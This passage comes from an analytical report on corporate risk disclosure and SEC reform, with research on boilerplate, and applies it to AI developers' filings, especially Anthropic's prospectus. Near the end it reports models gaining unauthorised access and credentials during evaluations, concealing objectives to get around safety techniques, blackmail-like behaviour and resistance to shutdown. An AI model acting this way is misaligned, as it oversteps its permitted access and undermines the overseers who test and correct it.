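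The link between vague text and success in court came mainly from omitting the names of people, organisations and places. Omitting numbers and dates seems to have mattered much less. A developer that published its monitoring failure rate might therefore add less to its legal risk than one that named the affected customer, although the evidence for this is thin.

SEC staff can also discourage boilerplate by sending comment letters. Cazier and colleagues looked at 33,725 annual filings from 2005 to 2015. Just under 5% of them drew a letter about risk factors. The important measure here was how standardised the text was. They counted a sentence as standardised if at least ten, or at least a tenth, of its three-word phrases were common in other risk sections from the same industry. On average, these sentences contained 55% of the words in a risk section.

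Companies with more standardised text received slightly fewer letters. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter for standardisation lowered the chance of a letter by about half a percentage point, or roughly a tenth of the average chance. Phrases that were common across all industries made no difference, possibly because SEC staff specialise by industry, so they get used to that industry's usual text and notice departures from it.

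In a random sample of 200 letters, SEC staff asked for more specific information 84 times, more than for anything else. They asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only seven times. So the SEC objects to vague text when it writes to a company, but it is a little less likely to write to a company whose text resembles its competitors'. This is probably a minor cause of boilerplate compared with the courts, because the effect is small and a letter costs a company much less than a lawsuit.

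### Copying in the Covid-19 pandemic

Companies also copy because they share advisers. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC comment letters, and uses it to help clients draft their own text and to estimate how likely they are to receive a letter.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a good opportunity to see how companies copy risk disclosures, because nearly every company faced the same new risk at the same time and none had an old paragraph to reuse. The pandemic also affected, say, a cruise line and a maker of video-conferencing software very differently, so companies had plenty of specific things to write.

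In *Covid-19 Risk Factors and Boilerplate Disclosure*, law professors Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard studied what 3,000 companies wrote about the pandemic in their annual and quarterly reports from January 2020 to the end of 2023. The law firm Allen Matkins quotes the paper's main findings. Across a range of measures, Choi and colleagues found "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures, which produced considerable boilerplate. The text was then "slow to change, even when the facts on the ground have evolved". They conclude that companies write something individual only when they expect to gain from it beyond satisfying the SEC's general requirements, roughly as the model above predicts.

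Some of this copying was probably harmless. In March 2020 very few managers knew how the pandemic would affect them, and a company with nothing of its own to report could reasonably use a competitor's wording. The slow changes afterwards are harder to excuse, because by 2022 managers had two years of results to draw on and updating a paragraph about Covid would have revealed few trade secrets.

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the first to publish could strongly influence the rest. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably read Anthropic's prospectus closely before OpenAI publishes its own. Similarly, the first developer to file a safety narrative might determine how vague the others can be.

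### The SEC's attempts to fix it

The SEC's main attempt to shorten risk factors was a 2020 rule requiring a summary when the section runs to more than 15 pages. The SEC hoped companies would cut their text to avoid writing one. Atkins concedes that some may have done so, but says that many more kept the long section and added a summary, and that the section grew longer at many large companies. In *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023), Deloitte and the University of Southern California studied 440 S&P 500 companies that had each filed three annual reports since the change. They found that length stabilised in the third year after earlier increases.

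The rule was unlikely to have much effect, because a lawyer can write a two-page summary in a few hours. In the model, a company that deletes a generic warning raises its expected costs by almost $2 million.

In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (July 2026) put more of the blame on companies. He had heard that some are reluctant to delete anything and that some include a disclosure simply because a competitor has it, and he warned of a "disclosure death spiral". He also spoke favourably of a "materiality overlay", recommended by several law firms, which would let companies omit anything Regulation S-K requires if it is not material. This might shorten other parts of a filing, but it would do little to shorten risk factors, because Item 105 already requires only material risks and companies list others anyway.

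Atkins had proposed two more direct remedies in February, and the choice between them depends on what risk factors are for. If managers write risk factors to inform investors, the SEC or the company itself could publish a standard list of risks that apply to most companies, such as natural disasters, geopolitical conflict and new legislation. A company could refer to the list in its annual report and write only about the risks particular to it. Atkins compares the list to the "general terms and conditions" of investing.

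Allen Matkins had suggested a stricter version about a decade earlier, in which companies would have to use the SEC's list and could write in their own words only to add details or to describe risks that were not on it. A company that relied on key personnel might add, for example, the average age of its senior managers and whether they smoked. The firm also wanted separate lists for particular industries. Separate lists would matter for AI developers because most of their boilerplate is about risks that they share with one another but not with companies in general. A warning that models may produce harmful output, for example, would not belong on Atkins's list.

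Companies may write risk factors mainly to defend themselves in court. Atkins would instead protect them with a new safe harbor. The SEC could adopt a rule that failing to discuss the effects of publicised events is not a material omission if those events are reasonably likely to affect most companies. Companies would then have less reason to warn about events such as wars and hurricanes.

Lawyers have reacted with interest and some doubt. The D&O Diary's *SEC Chair Atkins Proposed Further Securities Litigation and Disclosure Reform* (2026) welcomes the idea as possible protection against suits that follow any widely reported disaster, but notes that Atkins gave few details. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) objects that "most companies" is a subjective threshold that courts could read differently, and that investors could end up less prepared for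 broad disruptions. Jenkins (2026), in *Disclosure Reform*, doubts that the SEC can solve the problem at all, because it can protect companies only from liability under the securities laws and they also face disclosure claims from elsewhere.

The new safe harbor would also have to be compatible with the one from 1995. Suppose a company drops its warning about natural disasters, and a hurricane then ruins its revenue forecast. Under Atkins's rule, investors could not sue over the missing warning, but they could still sue over the forecast, and the company would have one fewer cautionary statement to use in its defense. A careful lawyer would probably keep the warning unless the SEC explicitly addressed this problem.

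Even if the remedies worked, they would mostly make risk factors shorter. Readers could find the specific passages more easily, but companies would not write more of them. In the model, removing the legal benefit of a generic warning does not reduce the $1.7 million cost of publishing a specific one.

As of early December 2026, the SEC appears not to have formally proposed any of these ideas, or any other change to risk factors or the MD&A. It had received more than 100 comment letters on its wider review of Regulation S-K by July. Ho (2026), in *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures*, reported after 26 August that the agency planned to issue the wider proposal in the fall but had not yet sent a draft to the White House for review. On 13 November the SEC proposed changes to the rules on executive pay, but the list of amended rules in its *Executive Compensation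 Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not include Item 105 (risk factors) or Item 303 (MD&A).

The SEC has also been considering a change to how often companies report. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that, as of February, President Trump had directed the SEC to look at replacing quarterly reports with semiannual ones. James Moloney, who runs the division that reviews company filings, seemed to favour a flexible approach, since quarterly reports may still suit some companies. A company that switched would publish an MD&A twice a year instead of four times. If managers noticed a new trend just after filing, investors might wait more than six months to read about it, unless it led to an event that requires an 8-K. Frontier developers can release several new models in that time.

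## How much do risk factors and management discussions tell investors?

Text that lawyers write to protect a company can still inform investors. A company may reveal information by adding a warning that wasn't in last year's filing, even if the warning is vague. Accounting researchers have searched tens of thousands of filings for such signs, mostly with software, and found some useful information in both risk factors and the MD&A. But many of the effects are small, and the studies seldom show that the text itself caused them.

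### How researchers measure text

The simplest measure is length. Researchers count all the words in a section, or only those on a list of risk terms. Companies that face more risk usually write more, but so do companies with more cautious lawyers, and researchers cannot distinguish the two from a word count.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific companies' risk-factor disclosures are. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with sums of money, percentages, dates and times, and divided the total by the number of words. By this measure, a company that names Microsoft as its supplier is more specific than one that mentions "a supplier". Accounting students rated a sample of the disclosures, and their ratings agreed moderately well with the software's (a correlation of 0.51). But the measure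 would give a high score to a list of the cities where an AI developer has offices and a score of zero to the statement "our newest model often tries to evade our monitoring".

To measure repetition, Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, broke each text into overlapping three-word phrases and compared the phrases in two texts:

Resemblance = phrases that appear in both texts ÷ different phrases that appear in either

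Suppose a developer changes "our safeguards may not be effective" to "our safeguards may not always be effective". The two versions share two of seven three-word phrases, for a similarity score of 0.29. Changing "our safeguards failed 12 times in May" to "our safeguards failed 90 times in May" leaves two of eight phrases shared, for a score of 0.25. The software scores these edits almost the same, though only the second gives readers new information.

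How much boilerplate researchers find also depends heavily on which texts they compare. Nelson and Pritchard compared the risk factors of pairs of companies and found that the typical pair shared only about 1% of its phrases. Cazier and colleagues instead compared each sentence with the usual phrases of its industry, and they classed more than half of the average risk section as standardised. Both findings can be true because a company can copy a little from each of fifty competitors and hardly resemble any one of them.

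Other measures use readers' reactions instead of the text. Researchers can measure how far a share price moves in the three days around a filing, beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. They usually ignore the direction, because a frank warning may be better or worse than investors feared. They can also measure how much people trade, how much the price swings in the following year, and how well analysts forecast it. All of these miss information that investors already had or failed to notice. Because the risk factors are in the same document as the MD&A and the audited accounts, it is also hard to know which part investors reacted to.

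### How specific are risk factors?

In 2016 Lukomnik, who ran a research institute for investors, sent the SEC a review of risk factors that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had done for the institute. Ernst & Young's staff sorted by hand all 1,100 risk factors from the five largest US companies in each of ten sectors. The average company had 22 risk factors, totaling about 6,200 words.

| What the risk factor contains | Share of risk factors |
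|---|---|
| How the risk could affect the company | 91% |
| Specific detail, such as figures, products or named people | 35% |
| What the company does to reduce the risk | 20% |
| How the risk is changing | 19% |

These figures probably overstate how informative the disclosures were. A couple of words were enough for a risk factor to count, and much of the specific detail was already available elsewhere in the annual report. Statements about effects were typically vague, such as that a risk could reduce demand or profits. Many companies reported trends that a knowledgeable reader would already have known about, such as more sophisticated cyberattacks and more litigation.

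Companies were most likely to explain what they did about a risk when the subject was cybersecurity. The more concrete passages mentioned passwords, encryption, back-up systems and network monitoring. A reader could learn from these that the company had ordinary defences, but not how often those defences failed. The review covered only very large companies in a single year and did not check whether any of the risks later occurred.

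Hope and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. They found about five names or figures per hundred words (not counting very common words such as "the") in risk factors, and about 23 in the MD&A. Some of this difference is inevitable, because managers use the MD&A to explain the accounts and have to quote sums of money and dates. Over the same period, the average risk section grew from about 4,200 words to 6,050. Companies added specific details, but they added general text a little faster, so the share of names and figures fell slightly.

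Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found a similar pattern in whole annual reports, which became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for almost all the growth in length.

### Do investors react to risk factors?

Even so, companies' risk factors differ. Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted risk-related words in the risk factors that companies filed between 2005 and 2008. According to Hope and colleagues' summary of the results, companies with a lot of debt wrote more about debt, and companies whose share prices had been volatile wrote more about risks specific to them. Companies that used more risk words also had more volatile share prices afterwards, even after the researchers allowed for past volatility. A reader could therefore learn something about a company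 from which risks its lawyers wrote most about, although people who followed the company presumably already knew about its debt.

*Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (Kravet and Muslu, 2013) instead looked at changes within each company, counting the sentences in annual reports from 1994 to 2007 that contained words about risk or uncertainty. When a company added more of these sentences, investors traded more around the filing, its share price became more volatile, and analysts' forecast revisions varied more. The link was weaker where a company's increase differed from its industry's. One would expect a stronger link there if companies added sentences only to describe their own problems.

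Hope and colleagues found that investors reacted slightly more strongly to specific text than to vague text. Filings with about three more names or figures per hundred words (one standard deviation) had price movements 0.08 percentage points larger, compared with an average movement of 4% around a filing. Their trading volume was about 2% higher.

Companies that write more specific disclosures might have share prices that react more to all news. To check, the researchers compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its price reactions between 2001 and 2004, before the section was compulsory, and found no relationship. This is evidence against that explanation, but the check used fewer than a third as many filings as the main analysis and could have missed a small effect.

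In the same study, investors reacted to specific risk factors only at companies that reported no spending on research and development. Companies that spent heavily on research also wrote less specifically, probably because they had more to lose from informing competitors. Frontier developers spend heavily on research, so the study offers no evidence that investors would react to specific risk factors from them.

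Investors also reacted to figures, especially sums of money and dates, but not detectably to names. By contrast, Cazier and colleagues found that in court it was mainly names that seemed to weaken a company's defence. If both results hold up, a company could publish the details that investors use most without adding much to its legal risk. But each result comes from a secondary analysis in one study, so this is only a promising possibility.

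The same study tested whether specific text helps experts judge risk. Since 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to publish central, optimistic and pessimistic estimates of a share's price in a year's time. If analysts understand how risky a company is, the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates should be widest where the central estimate later proves furthest off. The researchers found this pattern for companies whose risk factors were in the most specific fifth, but no reliable relationship for those in the least specific fifth.

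This study comes unusually close to measuring informativeness because it tests whether knowledgeable readers judged risk better. But it covers only 627 company-years, all from one bank. The analysts may also have understood the companies with specific disclosures better for other reasons, for example because those companies answered questions more openly.

### New warnings

Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021), in *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, counted how many individual risk factors each company had added or removed since the previous year. They used 33,797 annual reports from 2006 to 2019. The fifth of companies with the most changes added or removed an average of about 16 risk factors a year, while the fifth with the fewest averaged less than one.

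Lyle and colleagues measured the reaction using the price of options, which investors can buy to protect themselves against large swings in a share price. Investors usually pay more for this protection than the later swings justify. The excess, called the variance risk premium, tends to be larger when people are unsure how risky a company is. The researchers matched companies in the top fifth for changes with companies in the bottom fifth that were similar in industry, size, past volatility and other respects. At companies with few changes, option prices implied a variance roughly 58% higher than the researchers' estimate of the variance that followed, compared with about 51% higher at companies with many changes.

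The total change in word count made no detectable difference, so it seems that adding a new risk matters and padding an old one doesn't. However, the researchers identified new risks by comparing headings, so they would not have counted a new risk if a company kept the heading "Our security measures may fail" and added a description of a serious failure below it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kravet and Muslu, who found that more risk text went with more volatility, but both could be right. Suppose investors think a developer's chance of a serious incident is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and after reading a new warning they narrow that to between 12% and 15%. They now expect more trouble but are less unsure about how much. Researchers can read either a rise in volatility or a fall in uncertainty as evidence that investors learned something from the text, so few results other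 than no reaction at all would suggest that it was uninformative.

A disclosure may still be informative even if share prices don't react to it. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports. Share prices did not react noticeably when a company published heavily altered text, but over the following months these companies had lower returns than companies that had changed little of their text. The changes also helped to predict lower profits and bankruptcies. An investor who bought shares in the companies whose risk factors changed least and bet against those whose risk factors changed most would have earned up to 1.88% a month, after adjusting for standard market risks.

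One of the paper's examples is Baxter, a maker of medical equipment. Its annual report of February 2010 had much new text about the US Food and Drug Administration and about its infusion pumps. The share price barely moved when the report came out, but it fell sharply that spring, when the regulator ordered a recall of the pumps. The report contained a warning, but most investors seem not to have compared it with the previous report.

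The 1.88% figure is the best of many results, and patterns in past returns often fade after researchers publish them. Readers can now also ask an AI model to compare two filings in seconds, which should make such changes harder to overlook. Still, the study is good evidence that a dull, repetitive document can contain a useful signal. The repetition may even help, because a new paragraph is more informative in a section that rarely changes.

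Later findings are mixed. According to Lyle and colleagues, Gaulin (2017) found that newly added risk factors helped predict losses and falling earnings. They also report that Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that risk factors became less informative after the 2008 financial crisis, possibly because companies focused more on lawsuits.

### Boilerplate in prospectuses

Prospectuses are useful for studying boilerplate because investors know relatively little about a company that is selling shares for the first time. McClane (2019), in *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, used software to compare each of 2,751 US prospectuses from 1996 to 2015 with other companies' recent prospectuses, and counted matching text as boilerplate. On average, 32% of the risk factor text was boilerplate.

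The online furniture shop Wayfair was well above the average, at 50%. Its prospectus listed furniture stores, big-box retailers and other kinds of seller as competitors, but did not name Overstock, a website with a similar business. When analysts pointed this out some months later, Wayfair's shares fell by more than 11% in a day. Investors sued, but a judge dismissed the case. Every statement in that risk factor may have been true, but the missing name still mattered a good deal to investors.

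Across the whole sample, companies with an extra 10% of boilerplate saved about $65,000 in legal fees. But they sold their shares for further below what the market proved willing to pay, which lost them up to $6 million. Analysts disagreed more about these companies, and investors were 1.5% to 4% more likely to sue with each extra 10% of boilerplate in some sections of the prospectus.

The evidence from the courts covers only companies that investors had already sued. McClane's results suggest that vague text may also make a lawsuit more likely, at least after a public offering. A lawyer who thinks only about winning the case could therefore give a company poor advice.

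The text probably does not account for the whole $6 million. If it did, the sum would easily outweigh the $1.44 million that the developer in the earlier calculation needed to gain before it would disclose a hidden weakness. But McClane thinks that boilerplate mostly substitutes for producing information, either because a company wants to hide something or because its advisers have cut short their investigation. Investors may pay less for such a company because it is secretive or badly prepared, and rewriting its prospectus would not fix that. A company can also gain from a higher offer price only once, whereas a safety narrative would continue for years.

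### What happened when risk factors became compulsory

Companies wrote risk factors in annual reports before the SEC required them to, because the 1995 safe harbor gave legal protection to companies that published warnings. Nelson and Pritchard used this to compare voluntary with compulsory disclosure. They used each company's size, share price and trading to estimate its chance of facing a securities class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many investors. In a typical year, the chance was about 0.7% for the median company and averaged 13% for the top tenth. Using these estimates, they selected 181 companies with a high risk of being sued and 112 with a low risk, and read their annual reports from 1996 to 2010.

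While disclosure was voluntary, the high-risk companies wrote more, repeated less of the previous year's text and used slightly simpler language. Their median risk section grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. The median at low-risk companies never exceeded 600 words until 2005, when the SEC's rule made disclosure mandatory and the median jumped. The differences in repetition and readability then largely disappeared, although the high-risk companies still wrote more than twice as much.

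The researchers next tested whether longer risk sections predicted how volatile a company's shares would be over the following year and how closely the shares would follow the overall market. Under the voluntary system, longer sections predicted both at high-risk companies but neither at low-risk companies, where, if anything, longer sections came before calmer share prices. After 2005, the researchers no longer found a difference between the groups.

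After the SEC's requirement, the length of a company's risk disclosure no longer told investors more at high-risk companies than at low-risk ones, but the reason differed between the two outcomes. For volatility, length became a useful signal at low-risk companies too. For movement with the market, it stopped being useful at high-risk companies, which left it uninformative in both groups. The requirement therefore got a meaningful response from companies that had previously had little reason to write anything, but it may have reduced what investors could learn from companies whose voluntary disclosures were already informative.

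There are several reasons to be careful with this study. The years after 2005 include the 2008 financial crisis, which made nearly all share prices more volatile and could have changed what the length of risk factors predicts. The researchers also found that repetition and readability did not predict risk in either period, so their evidence that disclosure was "informative" rests on its length rather than its content. High-risk companies also lengthened their risk factors when their chance of a lawsuit rose, but did not shorten them when it fell. If that continues, length will reflect a company's past risks as well as its current ones.

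### What the MD&A adds

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, compared the words in each company's MD&A with those of the year before, for fiscal years 1997 to 2006. Companies that had been through larger economic changes rewrote more, and their share prices moved further when they filed. But analysts did not revise their earnings forecasts any more for these companies, perhaps because managers had already told them the news.

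They also found that the MD&A got worse over the decade, despite the SEC's 2003 guidance. It became longer, companies changed less of it each year, and investors reacted less strongly to the changes.

Li (2010), in *The Information Content of Forward-Looking Statements in Corporate Filings*, found that managers who wrote more positively about the future went on to report higher earnings, even after Li controlled for current performance and other predictors. Li trained software on 30,000 sentences that readers had classified by hand as positive, negative or neutral, then used it to classify about 13 million forward-looking statements in the management discussion sections of more than 140,000 annual and quarterly reports from 1994 to 2007.

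Counting positive and negative words from standard dictionaries did not reveal this link. Some studies that report empty text may therefore be using software that misses the information in it. Li also found no clear trend in how informative the MD&A was over the period, whereas Brown and Tucker found a decline. The two studies measured different things, and managers can write less new text each year while still revealing their expectations through its tone.

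Managers also seem to choose where to put bad news. Companies usually announce results in a press release, which gets most of the attention, and often file the full report with the MD&A later. In *Managers' Use of Language Across Alternative Disclosure Outlets*, Davis and Tama-Sweet (2012) found that press releases were less pessimistic than MD&As, especially where managers had a strong reason to want a good reaction from investors. Pessimistic language in the MD&A predicted lower future profits, even after they accounted for the press release. The legal duty probably explains part of the difference in tone, because managers can more safely leave a known problem out of a press release than out of an MD&A.

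Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Bloated Disclosures*, used a language model to summarise MD&As and transcripts of managers' calls with investors. The summaries were much shorter than the originals, and their tone explained share price reactions better. Much of a typical MD&A therefore seems to obscure the useful information.

None of these studies can show whether the SEC's 2020 amendments made either section more informative, because nearly all the filings they cover date from before the changes. The evidence from later years mostly concerns the length of risk factors and the copying of Covid-19 warnings. Better evidence will be hard to get, because the amendments began to apply to all public companies within a few months of each other, during the pandemic, and researchers have no obvious group of unaffected companies for comparison.

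### Comparing the two sections

The table sets the evidence against the four tests for informative text.

| Test | Risk factors | MD&A |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the company | About 5 names or figures per 100 words | About 23 per 100 words |
| Changes with the facts | More repetitive than the MD&A in every year from 1997 to 2010 | Companies rewrite more after larger economic changes, but rewrote less over time |
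| Differs between companies | Topics match each company's risks, but much of the wording is shared | Little direct evidence in these studies |
| Predicts something | New or rewritten text comes before lower returns and profits | Tone comes before higher or lower profits |

The MD&A scores higher than risk factors on specificity and change, but these measures overstate the difference. If a company writes "revenue rose 8%" one year and "revenue rose 5%" the next, the software counts the text as new and specific, though the reader could have got both numbers from the accounts. Neither measure shows whether managers explained why growth slowed, which is the purpose of the section.

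The MD&A is not clearly more predictive than the risk factors section. The largest returns in *Lazy Prices* came from changes to risk factors. The useful part of a risk section seems to be the small amount of text that changes. In the MD&A, useful information is probably spread more evenly, and a reader can learn from its tone as well as from what is new.

The findings about the text are fairly secure, because researchers can count words, figures and repeated phrases directly. The findings about investors are nearly all correlations. Nobody has randomly assigned companies to write specific or vague text, and companies that write specific text probably differ from others in many ways. The placebo check by Hope and colleagues and the matching by Lyle and colleagues rule out some alternative explanations. The 2005 rule that Nelson and Pritchard studied comes closest to an experiment, but it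 took effect for both of their groups at once.

These methods would also be of little use for checking a safety narrative, because they need share prices or many companies, and usually both. Hope and colleagues needed 14,865 reports to detect their effect with reasonable confidence. If five frontier developers each filed one report a year, they would produce only 50 in ten years. With 50 reports of similar variability, the effect would have to be about fifteen times as large to be detectable, or well over one percentage point of extra price movement. OpenAI has no public share price, and Alphabet's depends mostly on businesses other than Gemini.

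Share prices also reflect only what matters to shareholders, so a disclosure about a danger that falls entirely on other people could look like boilerplate under these methods.

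## What have investors been told about AI risk?

There are too few AI developers for a statistical study, but anyone can read their filings and apply the four tests by hand. Most of what investors read about AI risk, though, comes from companies that use AI but don't develop it, such as banks, retailers and drug makers.

### Companies that use AI

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, analysed more than 30,000 annual reports (10-Ks). The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from about 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks, and increasingly about cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. Many of these passages were vague or did not explain what the company was doing about the risk.

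The increase resembles the spread of Covid-19 warnings in 2020. But a count of mentions gives the same weight to a retailer with a customer service chatbot as to a lender that lets software decide who gets a loan. In 2020, readers could at least infer from an AI warning that the company had thought about the subject. Now that nearly half of companies include one, readers can learn something only from its contents.

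The Social Science Research Council counted 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks, the short reports that companies file after certain events. This figure doesn't measure AI incidents, because companies also use 8-Ks to file their quarterly press releases, many of which presumably mention AI as a selling point. Since 2023 companies have had to file an 8-K after a material cybersecurity incident, which could cover some break-ins by AI agents. But the SEC's list of reportable events has no item for AI safety failures as such. If a developer discovered that a model had been deceiving its testers, it could report this under "other events", but it would not have to.

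### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta wrote MD&As for years before they trained large language models. Alphabet warned in its annual report for 2024 that its AI could produce harmful or inaccurate content, discriminate, infringe intellectual property, or cause privacy and security problems. Microsoft's report for the year to June 2025 covered flawed algorithms, biased data and offensive or illegal output. Meta's report for 2024 covered misinformation, bias and harmful content, among other things. These are all ways for a product to offend people or break the law, and most of the wording would still be true if the three companies swapped it.

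In the MD&A, companies discussed AI mainly as an investment. Microsoft, for example, explained that building AI infrastructure had reduced the gross margin of its cloud business. This is a known trend with a clear cause, and Item 303 seems to work well once AI affects the accounts.

Severe safety risks mostly haven't affected the accounts of companies as large as Alphabet. Alphabet's 2024 revenue was $350 billion, so a safety failure that cost it $100 million would equal about 0.03% of revenue.

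### The size of Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of what securities law can get a developer to reveal, because Anthropic has no search or advertising business that would make a safety failure look small by comparison. The risk factors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) begin on page 26. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%. The prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, has 38 pages of them out of more than 250, or at most 15%.

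Anthropic's risk factors contain about 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). That is about eleven times as long as the average risk factor section in Ernst & Young's review of very large companies. Most people would need nearly five hours to read it.

The length is weak evidence of unusual danger or honesty, though. According to Mills, Meta's risk factors had 15,600 words when it went public as Facebook in 2012, while those of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400, even though few people fear that quantum computers will cause human extinction. Some of Anthropic's pages also concern ordinary business matters or its complicated share structure. SpaceX's section had to cover rockets and satellites as well as Grok, so its shorter length does not show that the company is more secretive about AI or that Grok is safer.

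### What only Anthropic could have written

The table sorts some of the prospectus's statements by whether another frontier developer could have published them unchanged. The statements come from *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Mills, Ortutay, Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026).

| Anthropic's statement | Could a rival have written it? |
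|---|---|
| Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations | No |
| It is fighting the Department of War in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk | No |
| It has underestimated how much computing power it would need | Only if the rival had made the same mistake |
| Its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research | Probably OpenAI |
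| Its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" | Yes, but few would want to |
| Advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Yes |
| Autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention | Yes |
| A serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation | Yes |
| The insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe | Yes |

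The cybersecurity incidents are the clearest example of specific text. In one, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That statement helps readers distinguish a model that attacked the wrong target from one that was working against its developer, but they have to trust Anthropic's own investigation. They would also need to know how many evaluations Anthropic had run to calculate a failure rate from the four cases.

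Anthropic had little to lose by being specific about its dispute with the government, because the facts were already public. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation. Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause significant reputational harm however the litigation ended. Companies find it easiest to be specific about what journalists have already covered, as the earlier model of the drafter's choice predicts.

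The statement about Claude writing code was also already public. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) had reported in August, from one of Anthropic's risk reports, that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic did explain in the prospectus why investors should care. A misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) doing safety research could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models.

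The warning about measuring alignment could change how readers interpret Anthropic's other publications. The company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. If that continues, a good result on a future safety test will be weaker evidence that the model is safe. Knowledgeable readers would already have suspected this, but might be more confident of it after hearing it from the people who run the tests. The warning would have been much more useful if the company had indicated which measurements had become less reliable and by how much.

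Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This is lawyers' usual wording for a risk that has already happened, and any developer could say it. Anthropic similarly told investors that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. In 2025, it had published experiments showing such behaviour.

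### One warning in three versions

Anthropic amended the prospectus three times before selling any shares, and the changes to one risk factor are the best evidence that the prospectus could be updated in response to events. That risk factor concerned AI speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect AI progress at twice the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that increase, because extra staff or computing power could also speed up research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

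| Date | Would Anthropic notice an acceleration in time? | Has it met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice until afterwards | No statement that it was close |
| 2 November | In the past, it had not noticed until afterwards | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model exceeds it |
| 10 November | Same as 2 November | It has met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

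In October, Anthropic warned that its research might speed up a great deal before the company noticed. A week later, it admitted that this had happened before. It seems unlikely that the acceleration both happened and was discovered within that week, so the first version probably presented a past event as hypothetical. Facebook's investors sued over a warning that did the same.

The text about the threshold changed even faster. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the new wording in the 2 November amendment, and *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (IT之家, 2026) gives a longer extract in Chinese translation. According to Zinner, whose newsletter lists a bot as co-author, Anthropic wrote in the 10 November version that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" and deleted the sentence about its current models.

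Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. This is compatible with the determination, which concerns the expected pace of research rather than a single model. But someone who read only the model's documentation would have missed a major change in the company's assessment.

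Securities law probably contributed to this revision. Under Section 11, a company's liability depends on whether its registration statement was accurate and complete when it took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November. Leaving in an outdated paragraph about the threshold would have been risky, especially since the 1995 safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings. We can't tell whether Anthropic would have announced the determination as quickly without a pending sale of shares, though it had said it planned to publish more about the acceleration soon. Still, this is a good example of a company revising a warning within days because its own assessment had changed.

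Software that compares filings could easily have missed the revision. Even if Anthropic had added 200 words, they would have been only 0.3% of the risk factor text. If the heading stayed the same, a count of new risk factors would have missed it too.

Zinner notes that, in the final version, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. An expert could reasonably raise their estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, but could not check the forecast behind the determination. Anthropic's next scheduled report to investors is its first 10-K in 2027, so the SEC's rules may not produce another update for months.

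### What the MD&A covered

The 2 November amendment also rewrote the MD&A, but to reflect Anthropic's third-quarter results. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, while the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations.

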